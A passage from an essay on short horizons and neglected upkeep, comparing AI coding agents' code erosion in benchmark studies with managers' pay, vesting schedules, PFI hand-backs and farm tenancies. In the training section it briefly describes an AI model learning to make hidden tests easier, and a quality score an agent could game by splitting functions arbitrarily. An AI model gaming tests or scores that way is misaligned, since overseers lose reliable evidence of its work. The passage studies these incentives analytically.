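In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Code complexity rose by about 42% on average and warnings from an automated code checker by about 30%, and both were still higher six months after adoption.

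Much of this increase came from having more code. After adjusting for project growth, there was no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects. The 9% figure is better evidence of poor design than the unadjusted increase, although the owner still has to maintain the extra code.

He and colleagues also found that projects with rising complexity added fewer lines in the following month, as one would expect from technical debt. But they estimate that it would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity to cancel out the boost from Cursor, and the actual increase was far smaller. They suspect that many developers got frustrated with the tool and used it less. Lines added are also a rough measure of progress, since a developer who merges two copies of a calculation may leave the project with fewer lines.

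The study can't separate the agent's choices from the developers'. A developer who saved a day by using Cursor could have spent part of it refactoring, or told the agent to refactor.

### Giving the code to another developer

*Echoes of AI* tested maintainability more directly, by having other people extend the code. Borg and colleagues recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these programs at random and extended it without AI.

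The developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to extend it, and those who received the other code took 173. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the AI-assisted code could have been considerably easier to extend or somewhat harder. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either.

This seems to conflict with the results from *SlopCodeBench*, but the tests differ. Borg and colleagues ran theirs in late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common, and most participants seem to have supervised the assistant closely. Each program was also passed to a new developer only once. Copying the tax lines would do that developer little harm and might even save them time, because the damage comes when someone later has to change both copies. Only a third of the people assigned to the second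 phase submitted a working program, so the experiment may also have missed some developers who had the most trouble.

Heavy use of AI didn't always lead to messy code. One experienced developer let the assistant do most of the work and mentored it like a new colleague. This produced 3,094 new lines and the highest code-quality score in the first phase.

### Do agents lack the skill or the incentive?

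He and colleagues suggest that training aimed at passing tests may be one reason for overly complicated code, but neither they nor the other studies in this section tested this. None of the studies trained the same model with shorter and longer horizons and compared the code it wrote.

The anti-slop prompt cut erosion by between a third and a little over half without any new training, which is some evidence that agents know more about good design than they use by default. A request for clean code makes upkeep part of the current task, so the agent can do it without caring about later changes. Similarly, one participant in *Echoes of AI* compared the assistant to an experienced but lazy programming partner, and said that pointing out a poor solution was usually enough to get a better one.

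Other failures look more like a lack of skill. In *SWE-CI*, breaking a working feature lowers the agent's own score, so a short horizon doesn't explain why agents do it. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of models and tools on 21 small C++ projects. Hidden tests checked what the program did, and further checks looked at its structure. The agents passed both in 36.2% of 483 attempts. In another 13.3%, the code worked but failed the structural checks. In about half, it failed the hidden tests.

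In one of these tasks, the agent had to extend an addition function to whole numbers, then decimals, then larger whole numbers. In 17 of the 23 attempts, the agent wrote a separate copy for each type of number, although one general version would have handled them all. Agents did worst when they had to limit how much the parts of a program depended on each other, with a pass rate of 4.3%. But the task descriptions didn't mention good structure, so the agents might have done better if asked for it.

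*SlopCodeBench* has a similar limitation. Its basic prompt doesn't mention that more checkpoints are coming, so an agent that follows the prompt closely always has a horizon of one checkpoint. Researchers could change only the horizon by telling half the agents that the current checkpoint is the last and the other half that seven more will follow.

Newer models have narrowed the gap in some respects. In *SWE-CI*, a company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones. The *SlopCodeBench* results for the basic prompt are more mixed:

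| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |

OpenAI's models wrote cleaner code with each release, while the code from Anthropic's models got slightly messier. Kimi K2.6 passed more than twice as many checkpoints as Kimi K2.5, but its code was also more eroded and more verbose. *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026), which studied older models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, reports that more capable models tend to write more bloated code. The results for OpenAI's models suggest that this isn't inevitable. Both companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude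 Opus 5.5, which ran the wholesale business. These might do better or worse.

### Rewarding upkeep in training

He and colleagues propose training models to write more readable code. A simple way to do this would be to score the code's condition at the end of each episode, which would give that condition a terminal value. But it is hard to find a score that the agent can't raise without doing the upkeep. For example, if the agent cuts the large function with a complexity of 20 into three arbitrary pieces, each with a complexity below 10, the program's erosion drops from 0.50 to zero, but the next programmer has to read three confusing functions instead of one.

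A training episode could also span several changes to the same program, with early edits earning credit for how well the later ones go. An agent that copied the tax lines would then lose reward when the tax rate changed. The later tests would have to stay hidden and out of the agent's control, or it might learn to make them easier, as the model in Farquhar and colleagues' programming task did.

This kind of training would be expensive. Running GPT 5.5 once through all 196 checkpoints of *SlopCodeBench* cost about $296, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each problem. It would also be hard to work out which of several hundred edits caused a failure five changes later.

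The agent would still have no reason to look after the code during the last change. Ending the episode at random would help, because the agent wouldn't know which change was the last, but only if the chance of another change was high enough. Copying the tax lines saves two hours and adds half an hour to each later change, so the agent has a reason to avoid copying only if it expects more than four later changes. If each change has the same chance of being followed by another, that chance has to be above 80%.

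## Managers whose pay ends before the investment returns

Company managers also leave before many of their decisions produce returns. But unlike an AI agent in a training episode, a manager can own shares in the company. Their price depends on profits that may arrive years after she leaves, so in principle owning them could lead her to plan as far ahead as the owners want.

### When the share price is enough

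In *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, Froot, Perold and Stein describe a manufacturer that spends $100m on modernising its plant. The investment returns nothing for two years, but the eventual savings have a present value of $300m. If investors understand the project, the company's value rises by $200m on the day it announces the plan, so a manager who sells her shares the next morning gains as much per share as one who keeps them for twenty years.

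The share price serves the same purpose as the landlord's £3,000 payment for each working ditch, and it would apply to upkeep as well. If investors knew that skipping a $1m repair would cost $3m later, the company's value would fall by $2m as soon as the manager skipped it.

The problem arises when investors know less than the manager. Froot and colleagues compare two companies that each spend an extra $100m on research and development for a return of $300m. Company A's investors understand the spending as well as its manager does, so its value rises by $200m. Company B's investors see only that profit has dropped by $100m. They can't tell whether the manager is investing or the existing business is failing, so they may reasonably value the shares lower. B's manager then has to choose between the interests of shareholders who will sell soon and those who will stay.

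### Cutting what investors can't see

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers would cut good investments to inflate profits even when investors see through it. Many economists had thought that managers would have no reason to do this, because they would gain nothing once investors learned to see through the inflated profits.

In his model, a company's underlying profit has a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a one-off part, which is noise. Nobody observes the two parts separately. The manager can skip investments that investors can't see, which raises this year's reported profit by b and costs the company c(b) next year. She gives up the least profitable projects first, so each further pound of reported profit costs more than the last. Shareholders, who require a return of r, do best when b is zero.

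After the year's results, the manager sells a fraction π of her shares and keeps the rest. (π can also stand for the chance of a takeover that forces her to sell.) Investors use reported profit to forecast later profit. If they put a weight of α on the latest year, an extra £1 of profit raises their forecast for every later year by £α, which adds £α/r to the company's value. The manager goes on cutting until

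c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

where c′(b) is next year's cost of the last pound she adds to this year's profit. Subtracting 1 gives the return that a hidden investment must earn before she will make it. These are the required returns when shareholders ask for 10%:

| Fraction sold soon (π) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 22% | 33% | 51% |
| 10% | 34% | 59% | 96% |
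| 20% | 65% | 120% | 203% |

In the model, a manager who plans to sell none of her shares makes the choice shareholders want, but one who plans to sell a tenth of them might reject a hidden investment that returns 50%. The model assumes that the whole cost of a cut arrives within a year, so these percentages show the direction of the effect and aren't forecasts.

Managers can get stuck making hidden cuts because investors mistake stopping for a decline in the business. Suppose that r is 10%, α is 0.3, and everyone expects managers to hide £2m of cuts each year, at a cost of £2.6m the year after. Investors add the £0.6m difference back to reported profit and value the company correctly. Now one manager makes no cuts. Her reported profit is £2m lower, and investors, assuming she made the usual cuts, conclude that the business has got worse. They lower their profit forecast by £0.6m a year,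 which reduces their valuation of the company by £6m. Skipping the cuts will add £2.6m to next year's profit, but by then she will have sold some of her shares at the lower price.

Managers and investors would both prefer that managers didn't cut investment and investors didn't suspect them of it. But if investors stopped suspecting cuts, any manager could gain by secretly making one. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma.

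The weight α depends on how much this year's profit reveals about later years. Stein's formula is

α = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2

where k is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, α is 0.62, and if lasting changes vary only a tenth as much, it is 0.27. A start-up whose future depends on an unfinished product may therefore feel less pressure than a mature company, because its current losses tell investors very little.

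The model predicts that managers will mostly avoid cutting spending on a new factory, because it is easy to see. Stein's examples of invisible investment include extra attention to clients and low prices that win customers for later. Much upkeep is also hard to see, since accountants usually record repairs, training and customer support as running costs. This makes the cuts hard to study, because the spending that is easiest to find in company accounts is also the spending that managers have least reason to cut.

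Share prices often rise when companies announce investments. Stein's model predicts this even though its managers hold back, because a manager who insists on a 59% return announces only excellent projects, and investors are right to welcome them. So the rise doesn't settle whether managers have a reason to hold back, although some economists took it as evidence that they don't.

Stein's only business example is Analog Devices, an American chip company that began investing in small technology firms in 1980. At first, its reported profits didn't include the small firms' losses. After accounting standards changed in 1985, they did, and the losses reduced profit by 18% on average over the next three years. The company put $9.7m into these ventures in 1984, $4.5m in 1986 and $6.1m in 1987, while its own research budget kept growing. But it reported the venture costs on a separate line, so investors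 could have allowed for them, and many other things might have changed at one company in three years.

### Chief executives near the exit

In a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 80% of managers said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target. Doing so may serve their own interests, since Terry found in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* that chief executives whose companies just missed their targets earned less and left more often.

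If short horizons cause managers to cut investment, we might expect spending to fall as a chief executive's departure approaches. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, looked for this pattern in industries that do a lot of research and found that chief executives spent less on R&D in their final years, though share ownership reduced the effect. They found no link between the cuts and poor company results, and no matching cuts in investments whose cost accountants spread over several years. This suggests that the executives were concerned with reported profit, because research spending usually reduces profit at once, while the cost of a machine reduces it a little each year.

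Gibbons and Murphy also expected chief executives to spend less on R&D and advertising in their last years, but in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (1992) they report that this spending tended to be highest then.

The choice of comparison may explain part of the conflict. Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, notes that most evidence of research cuts came from comparing different executives, such as older and younger ones. Older executives might run companies that need less research. When Cazier followed the same executives over time, in a broad sample from the S&P 1500 (an index of large and smaller US companies), he found no cuts.

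There is also the theoretical objection that companies publish their R&D spending, so it isn't hidden in the way Stein's model requires. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* raises this point and cites Cheng (2004), who found that boards' pay committees adjust executives' pay near retirement to discourage R&D cuts. If committees do this well, researchers will find few cuts even though executives are tempted to make them.

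A fixed-term contract is more like the farmer's lease than an ordinary retirement is, because both sides know the end date from the start. The magazine strategy+business described a study of executives on such contracts. Investment fell by 8% in the second-to-last year and by another 9% in the last, or about 16% in total. The study accounted for the executive's age and career, the company's size and its investment opportunities.

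### Investment that rises with tenure

However, the largest study of chief executives' time in office found that companies invested more after an executive's first three years. *CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach, 2013) examined 5,420 changes of chief executive at 2,991 US companies. It measured investment as capital spending plus acquisitions, divided by the value of the company's property, plant and equipment. This rate was about 6 percentage points lower in the first three years than afterwards, a large difference given the median rate of 24%.

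The pattern also appeared when the previous executive had died, fallen ill or retired after good results, so it doesn't seem limited to companies in trouble. Pan and colleagues argue that a new executive first sells off the failures the predecessor was unwilling to admit, and that later, as the executive appoints more of the board, nobody stops the company from growing too much. Investors reacted less favourably to acquisitions made later in an executive's tenure, and the next executive was more likely to close or sell divisions that dated from those years.

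A manager who no longer worries about the future can waste money as well as neglect upkeep. Fang, He and Conyon (2018), in *The CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China*, estimated how much Chinese companies spent beyond what their economic circumstances justified. They found that this excess rose in a chief executive's last two years in office. It rose less in privately controlled companies than in state-owned ones, and less where the executive owned shares or the board was more independent.

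Neither study measures upkeep, so managers with short horizons could still be neglecting it. A chief executive could buy a rival in her eighth year and leave the factory roof leaking. Still, these results are a reason not to treat every cut as harmful, because if managers tend to invest too much, a cut may be what the owners wanted.

### When shares are about to vest

For a manager who owns shares, the day she can sell them also matters. Companies often grant shares or options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) that the manager can't sell or use at first. The grant *vests* when this restriction ends.

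*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) used vesting dates to separate the effect of a short horizon from other reasons for cutting investment. A manager who expects bad news might sell shares and cut spending at the same time, so a link between actual sales and spending cuts would not show that a short horizon caused the cuts. Boards had set most vesting dates several years earlier, before anyone knew what opportunities the company would have in the quarter when the equity vested. The researchers studied 26,724 company quarters, mostly from 2006 to 2010, and compared each company with itself at other times.

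Managers sold more shares in quarters when more of their equity vested, and investment grew more slowly. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, growth in R&D and capital spending slowed by the equivalent of 0.2% of the company's assets a year. That is 11% of average investment, or about $1.8m a year at the median company. In the same quarters, companies were more likely to issue optimistic profit guidance, and chief executives sold many of their shares just after the guidance came out.

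The cuts were modest, perhaps because most managers still had a lot to lose. On average, $785,000 of a chief executive's equity vested in a quarter, while another $5.7m had yet to vest.

Edmans and colleagues considered two other explanations. Boards might have timed vesting to coincide with poor investment opportunities, but the link held when the researchers counted only grants at least two years old. The cuts might also have removed waste, but then other costs should probably have fallen relative to sales too, and they didn't. This evidence is indirect because nobody could observe whether the cancelled projects were any good.

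Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied a sudden change in when executives' stock options vested. A 2004 US accounting rule, FAS 123-R, required companies to deduct the cost of stock options from their profits, even for options granted years before that had not vested when the rule took effect. To avoid the charge, 723 companies let their chief executives' options vest early. The value of the executives' unvested incentives fell by 78%.

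The rule applied from each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. Companies whose years ended between June and December therefore had to comply earlier than those whose years ended between January and May. Otherwise the two groups were very similar. Each group tended to cut investment in the year when it brought vesting forward, and the median company cut it by $14m. Profits rose, and share prices rose briefly. Over the next year the executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

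The experiment isn't perfect, because the companies chose whether to bring vesting forward and only the timing was close to random. But a company's financial year has little to do with its need for a new laboratory, so it is hard to explain the timing of the cuts without the executives' incentives.

### Choosing things that wear out quickly

A short horizon can also change what managers buy. Schymik, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Capital (Mis)allocation, Incentives and Productivity*, used the same accounting rule to study this, because it made options less attractive and led companies to pay larger cash bonuses. They sorted investments by how much of their value disappears each year:

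| Investment | Yearly depreciation |
|---|---|
| Land | 0% |
| Buildings | 3% |
| Machines | 12% |
| Transport equipment | 16% |
| R&D | 20% |
| Computers | 30% |
| Advertising | 60% |

The sample covered 725 companies from 2000 to 2014. In about 80% of them, the chief executive held unused options in 2004, so the rule directly affected those companies. The researchers compared how these companies and the others divided their spending before and after the rule.

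The affected companies shifted toward assets that wear out faster. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit gains nothing from a building lasting another thirty years. Relative spending on an asset rose by 5% to 10% for every 10 percentage points of extra depreciation. Computers depreciate 27 points faster than buildings, which implies a shift of roughly 14% to 27% toward computers. The companies also began to require a return about 0.4 points higher on new projects, and their productivity fell.

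These effects followed a small change in when executives were paid. At affected companies, the average wait for pay fell by about two months, compared with a typical wait of a year and a half. Schymik and colleagues also show that a rational manager with a cash bonus behaves as if everything after the current year were worth a constant fraction of its full value. In their model, the reform lowered that fraction by 3%.

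However, the results aren't entirely consistent with the other studies. Dechow and Sloan treated R&D as the long-term investment, but in this study it depreciates faster than machines do. This study and Ladika and Sautner's also rely on the same accounting rule, so they are not fully independent evidence.

If managers cut investment because investors lack information about it, better information should reduce the cuts. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2022) tested this in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*. They measured how far ahead each industry plans by searching company filings for phrases such as "5-year strategic plan". In industries with long projects, companies invested more when analysts' long-range forecasts were more accurate, especially if managers had strong reasons to care about the current share price. The pattern tended to disappear among companies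 that reported quickly or published their investment plans. Spending that is eventually published can therefore still be hidden in practice, if the figures arrive after the manager has sold their shares.

The date when a manager can sell her shares seems to matter more reliably than the date when she leaves. The two can be years apart, so a study that looks only at final years will miss most vesting dates. A manager also can't plan around her departure unless she can predict it. Spending fell toward the end of fixed-term contracts, much as the farmer stopped clearing ditches near the end of her lease. An executive who might leave at any time has no predictable final period, like the farmer whose lease can end in any year.

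All these studies measure investment, and none separates out repairs or maintenance. Stein's model gives some reason to think upkeep suffers more, because outsiders see it less, but little here apart from the survey confirms it.

### Making managers wait for their pay

The obvious remedy is to delay when the manager can sell. A grant of 4,000 shares might vest all at once after four years, or at 1,000 a year. A manager who resigns before then usually loses any unvested shares. Most grants take three to five years to vest fully, and AI companies also grant shares to their staff on similar schedules.

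If the company makes a new grant every year, the manager always has some shares that she can't sell for another four years. Her horizon is then something like the rolling one of the farmer who always looked four years ahead and so cleared her ditches every year. It becomes fixed only when she knows which grant will be her last.

Delayed vesting discourages neglect even when upkeep is hidden, because the manager still owns her shares when the neglect eventually reduces profits. The vesting period therefore has to last as long as the neglect takes to show up in profits. Four years may be long enough for poor customer service to drive people away, but a roof leak can go unnoticed for longer.

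Unvested pay also lengthens managers' horizons by keeping them from leaving. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) found that chief executives' voluntary departure rate rose from 5% to 21% after the 723 companies removed their vesting periods.

However, the threat of losing unvested shares can also lead managers to neglect the long term. Edmans and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Laux (2012), in which a manager who would forfeit her shares if the board fired her takes short-sighted actions to keep her job. A company can avoid this by letting managers keep their unvested shares when they leave, but then the shares no longer discourage them from leaving.

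A *clawback* takes back pay that the manager has already received. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay from the previous three years if a correction to the accounts shows that it was too high. The rule covers only incorrect accounts, so it wouldn't apply to a manager who skips repairs but reports her profits honestly. A company could write a broader clawback that covered the state of the buildings, but it would need someone to judge their condition. It would also have to recover money that the manager might already have spent, which is harder than holding the pay back until later.

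*Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix, Sadzik and Sannikov, 2012) proposes putting the manager's pay into an account of cash and company shares, which follows two rules. The first keeps the proportion of shares high enough to make the manager work hard. Suppose the account holds $10m and must be 60% shares. If the share price halves, the account has $3m in shares and $4m in cash, so the company uses $1.2m of the cash to buy more shares and restore the 60%. The manager isn't rewarded for the fall, because she pays for the new shares with cash from her own account.

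The second rule releases the money gradually, continuing after the manager retires. If she can raise profits now at a cost that appears three years later, the account has to stay partly locked for three years after she leaves. For upkeep, this would extend her horizon past the date when the neglect shows. The account works only if the share price reflects the damage by then, so it would still fail for the roof that leaks unnoticed.

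### Why neglect can still grow at the end

The 2012 contract is designed to prevent manipulation entirely. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* (Marinovic and Varas, 2019) looks for the best contract when the owners may prefer to tolerate some manipulation. This contract also defers pay, but the manager's incentives vest faster as her tenure goes on. Her pay comes to depend heavily on short-term performance, and she manipulates most in her final years.

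A ten-year job roughly illustrates why this might happen. In year two, the owners can promise the manager shares that vest in year eight. The promise gives her a reason to work hard for six years and to avoid shortcuts that will do damage before year eight. By year nine, such a promise can no longer pay out before she leaves. The owners can then tie her pay to that year's profit, which encourages shortcuts, or to profits after she leaves, which depend partly on her successor.

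Neglect can therefore rise near the end of a manager's tenure even under the best contract the owners can afford. Researchers who find cuts in an executive's last year cannot conclude from this alone that the board was careless.

Paying managers after they leave is expensive because they dislike waiting and risk. A manager who discounts the future at 10% a year would need $1.61m in five years to give up $1m today. If the company earns 5% a year on the money it holds back, it has to set aside $1.26m now to pay her.

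Shares add risk. Suppose that an award is equally likely to end up worth $0.5m or $1.5m. A manager who has no other wealth, and who cares equally about each doubling of it, would accept about $0.87m for certain instead. The award has to be about 15% larger to make up for this. Together, the wait and the risk bring the cost of replacing $1m of ordinary pay to about $1.46m. (Real managers seem to dislike the risk too, since they tend to sell some of their shares when they vest.)

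The owners have to compare the cost of deferring the manager's pay with the loss from neglected investment. A $14m cut in investment loses them less than $14m, because the company keeps the money. If each dollar invested would have returned $1.10 in present value, they lose $1.4m. On these invented figures, deferring $3m of the manager's pay for five years would cost about as much as the owners would lose from the cut, and a longer deferral would cost more than it saved.

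Even so, many companies may have room to defer more pay. Edmans and colleagues cite Flammer and Bansal (2016), who found that shareholder proposals for longer-term pay improved long-run performance. Owners can also try to make deferral less necessary, for instance through depreciation rules that spread an asset's cost over the years in which it earns money, so that a manager's yearly bonus no longer penalises her for buying something durable.

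## Contracts that put a price on the asset's final condition

Deferred pay holds back a manager's money until any neglect shows. An owner can also pay or charge the decision-maker for the asset's condition on the day they leave. In the ditch example, a payment of £3,000 for each working stretch removed the effect of the lease's end. The parties to a real contract have to work out such a figure from receipts, surveys and negotiation, or do without it.

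### Paying for improvements

English law has tried two ways of calculating the payment. Under the *Agricultural Holdings (England) Act 1875*, a departing tenant could claim for drains and buildings she had paid for. She got back what she had spent, less a twentieth for each later year of her tenancy. The *Agricultural Holdings (England) Act 1883* based the payment on what the improvement was worth to an incoming tenant. (Landlords could opt out of the 1875 Act, and many did, so the later Act made compensation compulsory.)

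A tenant can easily prove cost with a dated bill, but cost is a poor guide to value. Suppose the 1875 formula had covered clearing ditches. A farmer who spent £1,000 clearing a stretch five years before leaving would get £750, although the work would still be worth about £1,770 to a patient landlord. If she spent £3,500 in her last year on clearing worth £3,000, she would get the full £3,500 back, so she would have no reason to avoid wasting the extra £500.

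A payment based on value gives the tenant the right incentives, but someone has to estimate what the farm would have been worth without the work. The *Agricultural Tenancies Act 1995*, which covers most newer farm tenancies in England and Wales, sets compensation at the amount the improvement adds to the holding's value when the tenancy ends. If farm rents fall before then, the tenant may get less for the same drains.

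The tenant also needs the landlord's written consent. This protects the landlord from paying for a barn he never wanted, but it lets him block a good one.

Ordinary repairs don't usually count as improvements, so a tenant who only keeps old ditches clear may have nothing to claim. Leases tend to deal with repairs by stating what condition the property must be in.

### Handing the asset back in good order

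A required condition is simpler than a price because someone only has to check whether the asset meets the standard, not value it. Suppose the lease requires at least eight working stretches of ditch at the end. The farmer then skips only her last two clearings instead of her last four, and hands back 8.1 stretches instead of 6.56. This cuts the joint loss from £8,000 to £4,000. She still does no more than the standard requires, so the landlord has to choose the right standard.

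The UK has used hand-back terms on a large scale. Under the private finance initiative (PFI), a private company finances, builds and maintains a school, hospital or road under a contract that usually lasts 25 to 30 years. A public authority pays the company a regular charge and in most cases takes over the asset when the contract ends. The government stopped using the model for new projects in 2018, but more than 700 contracts remained.

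The National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020), which looked at how authorities in England were preparing for these contracts to end, warned that companies have an incentive to limit maintenance in the final years because they can pay the savings to their investors. The farmer reasons the same way in her last four years, but here the contract is supposed to prevent it.

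The company will do the work if neglecting it would cost more. Of the authorities that responded to a survey, 35% relied mainly on withholding part of the monthly charge to enforce repairs. This becomes less effective towards the end of the contract, because fewer payments remain. Suppose a hospital's heating needs £400,000 of work, and the authority can withhold £30,000 for every month the company doesn't do it. The company will repair the heating if two years are left, because it could lose £720,000, but not if one year is left, because it could then lose only £360,000. On these invented figures, the authority has to find the fault at least 14 months before the contract ends.

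Once the contract ends, authorities have few ways to make the company finish the work. An owner could put a larger sum in a separate account and release it after a final inspection. The company would probably want to charge more, since it would have to wait for the money.

The survey suggests that many authorities knew too little to enforce a standard. These are the shares of respondents reporting each problem:

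| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Needs more knowledge of the asset's condition | About 55% |
| Doesn't keep a register of the assets | 50% |
| Lacks sufficient rights to monitor maintenance | About 35% |
| Doesn't monitor yearly maintenance spending | 30% |
| Contract doesn't cover how, or in what condition, to return the assets | About 25% |

PFI relied on companies to monitor and report on their own performance. This saved the authority the cost of inspection, but it meant the company supplied the evidence used to decide its own penalties. Of the authorities that had asked for information, 20% said the contractor had been uncooperative. Some contractors ignored requests or refused them because the contract didn't require an answer.

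Vague standards are also a problem. More than a third of respondents expected a formal dispute, and they expected 86% of these disputes to involve how much repair work the company owed. The companies also tend to have more practice than the authorities. The ten largest investors own over half of the UK contracts, while 182 of the 328 authorities have only one and so may negotiate a hand-back only once.

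Only nine respondents had taken over their assets, and four of them were dissatisfied with the assets' condition. Nine cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the survey doesn't show how the buildings would have fared under ordinary public ownership. Most of the contracts expire from 2025 onwards, so these early cases come from the oldest contracts, many of which predate the standard terms the Treasury introduced in 1999.

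Some problems can be fixed. Highways England, the public company that then ran England's main roads, worked through unclear clauses with its contractors and avoided disputes. It also began preparing seven or eight years before its contracts ended, early enough to leave time for inspections and penalties.

The authority may also have a short horizon. Some PFI schools have become academies, which are state schools independent of the local authority. The authority that signed the contract may still administer it but won't own the building when the contract ends. The National Audit Office noted that such an authority may have little incentive to put resources into the hand-back.

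### Writing the upkeep into the contract

A contract can also specify the work itself, such as servicing the boilers every spring and repainting the windows every five years. The owner then only has to check that the work was done. The contractor's horizon matters much less, because the contract can require a job in the last month as easily as in the first.

To write a maintenance schedule, the owner has to know in advance what the asset will need. A schedule written at the start of a 25-year contract may require a new boiler in year 15 even if the old one works perfectly, and leave out repairs for a fault that nobody predicted. The contractor also has no reason to do the work well if the inspector only checks that each job was done. Similarly, in Orlanski and colleagues' coding tests, telling agents to refactor at the end improved the code less than describing the clean code they should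 write.

Prescribed upkeep works best for jobs that are easy to see. In *Incomplete Contracts and Investment*, Jacoby and Mansuri (2002) explain that a landlord in rural Pakistan can pay a tenant or anyone else to dig a well, build an irrigation canal or clear land. Spreading farmyard manure is much harder to put in a contract. Farmers collect it from their own animals, cart it to the field and work it into the soil, so there is no bill to show. The landlord can't judge the work from the harvest, because a good crop might only be the result of good weather.

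Hiring records support this. Farmers almost never trusted hired workers to collect and spread manure, which made up 0.08% of paid farm labour days, compared with about 7% for weeding and two-thirds for harvesting.

Manure is also a long-lived investment. In field trials in India, it continued to raise grain yields for at least three years, and the effect in later seasons averaged 50% to 63% of the first season's effect. A tenant who leaves after one harvest therefore gives up much of the benefit.

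Tenants may use less manure because they are poorer than owners or have fewer cattle, so Jacoby and Mansuri compared plots that the same household owned and leased. Among 185 households that farmed both kinds of land, owned plots received nearly twice as much manure per acre as leased ones. The gap remained after adjusting for differences such as irrigation, soil and location.

Owners might also keep their best land and lease out the rest. To allow for this, the researchers predicted which plots were leased partly from how much land and equipment their owners had, since someone with a lot of land is likely to lease some of it out whatever the soil is like. This adjustment hardly changed the result. About 85% of the estimated effect remained when they compared plots with similar crops, so the choice of crops didn't explain much of it either.

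### Paying less for output

If nobody can measure upkeep, the owner may do better to reward output less, because a strong reward for one task draws time and attention away from other tasks that earn nothing. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) made this argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

Suppose a landowner hires a farm manager who will look after the ditches out of habit or pride, as long as she has time. Each extra hour she spends on the harvest brings the owner £20 but takes half an hour away from the ditches. An hour of ditch work is worth £30 to the owner in later years. The extra harvest hour is therefore worth only £5 overall, so that is what the owner should pay for it:

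bonus per hour of output = value of the hour − (upkeep hours lost × value of an upkeep hour)

If ditch work is worth £40 an hour, the owner should pay a flat wage with no bonus. If it is worth more, an extra hour of harvesting does harm even when it is unpaid. Holmström and Milgrom's full formula also divides the bonus by a number greater than one, which rises the more the manager dislikes risk and the more the harvest depends on luck.

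Under this design, the owner has to know roughly how much upkeep a bonus would displace and what that upkeep is worth, but doesn't have to measure the condition of the ditches. The design gives the manager less reason to bring in the harvest. It also relies on her doing some upkeep without a reward. If she would do none either way, a flat wage gives the owner a smaller harvest and a field that is just as silted.

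Holmström and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why people whose pay depends heavily on output often own their equipment. A contractor who keeps everything she earns with her own digger still has reason to look after it, because she loses money if she wears it out. An employee paid the same way but using a company digger would have more reason to drive it hard.

The farms in Pakistan offer a rough check on the argument. A tenant who pays a fixed rent keeps all of any extra harvest, while a sharecropper gives part of it to the landlord. If stronger rewards for the harvest drew effort away from the soil, fixed-rent plots should get less manure. They received about the same amount on average as sharecropped plots, although a somewhat smaller proportion of them received any. But manure also raises this year's harvest, so fixed-rent tenants gain more than sharecroppers from spreading it,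 and this may have offset any shift of effort away from the soil.

The final version of the study, Jacoby and Mansuri's *Land Tenancy and Non-Contractible Investment in Rural Pakistan* (2008), concludes that the main cause was that landlords couldn't fully commit to their tenants, which makes contract renewal important.

Weaker rewards in training might do little to stop AI agents from learning to leave tangled code. If passing the tests is an agent's only source of reward, halving that reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. However, some training methods also penalise an agent for moving too far from its original behaviour. With these methods, a weaker test reward should preserve more of that behaviour, which would help if the agent already wrote tidy code.

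### Spreading the cost over the years

A manager who leaves early may also reject a good investment because her accounts show the cost before the benefit. Suppose a machine costs 100 and returns 20, 40 and 80 over three years. At 10% interest, the returns have a present value of 111.3, so the owner wants the machine.

Many companies judge managers on *residual income*, which is profit after deducting depreciation and interest on the asset's remaining value in the accounts. Straight-line depreciation deducts a third of the cost each year. Rogerson, in *Intertemporal Cost Allocation and Managerial Investment Incentives* (1997), and Reichelstein, in *Investment Decisions and Managerial Performance Evaluation* (1997), showed that the company should instead spread the cost in proportion to the returns:

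charge in a year = cost × that year's return ÷ present value of all returns

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Straight-line depreciation plus interest | 43.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Manager's result | −23.3 | 0.0 | 43.3 |
| Charge in proportion to returns | 18.0 | 35.9 | 71.8 |
| Manager's result | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 |

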